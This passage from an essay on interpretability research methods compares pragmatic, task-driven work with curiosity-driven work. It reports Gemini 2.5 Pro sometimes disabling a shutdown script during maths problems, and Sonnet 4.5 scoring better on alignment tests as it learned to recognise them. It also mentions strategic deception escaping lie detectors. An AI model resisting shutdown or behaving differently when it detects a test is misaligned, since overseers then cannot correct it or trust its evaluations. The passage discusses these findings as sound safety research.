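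*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives another example. While working through maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This test of their explanation required no theory of how the model stores concepts.

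The pragmatists accept that curiosity-driven basic science may produce the biggest breakthroughs, though they disagree among themselves about how much of it to do. But they think researchers already favour such work because they enjoy it. They recommend exploring for a limited time, ideally two weeks, and then looking for a task that can confirm the insight. Testing a prediction can be such a task, so a row in the register could qualify if the answer mattered to one of their goals.

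### How a good score can hide a false assumption

Sonnet 4.5 also shows the danger of relying on task performance. Its perfect score on Anthropic's alignment tests was reassuring only if it behaved the same way outside tests. As it got better at recognising tests, its score improved but became less informative, a problem that higher scores on the same tests could never have revealed.

Google DeepMind's researchers give a similar warning about proxy tasks. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. The DeepMind team advises researchers to keep looking for ways a task might diverge from its goal. Doing this means auditing the task's assumptions, so the two schools differ mainly over how much auditing to do and when.

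Researchers differ more over explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation that reproduces a model's outputs from one that matches its internal steps. Researchers can't tell the two apart with a task that scores only outputs. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post, argues that if researchers must always beat simple baselines, the work that survives will be whatever beat them, whether or not it produced understanding.

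How much this matters depends on where people will use the result. Batch normalisation sped up training despite a doubtful explanation, and developers could see that it worked each time they used it. But steering against test recognition is mainly meant to help evaluate future models whose behaviour outside tests may be hard to observe. Google DeepMind's researchers say they can rarely study such goals directly, so they have to assume that what works on today's models will carry over. That assumption needs its own row, and researchers can test it with each new model.
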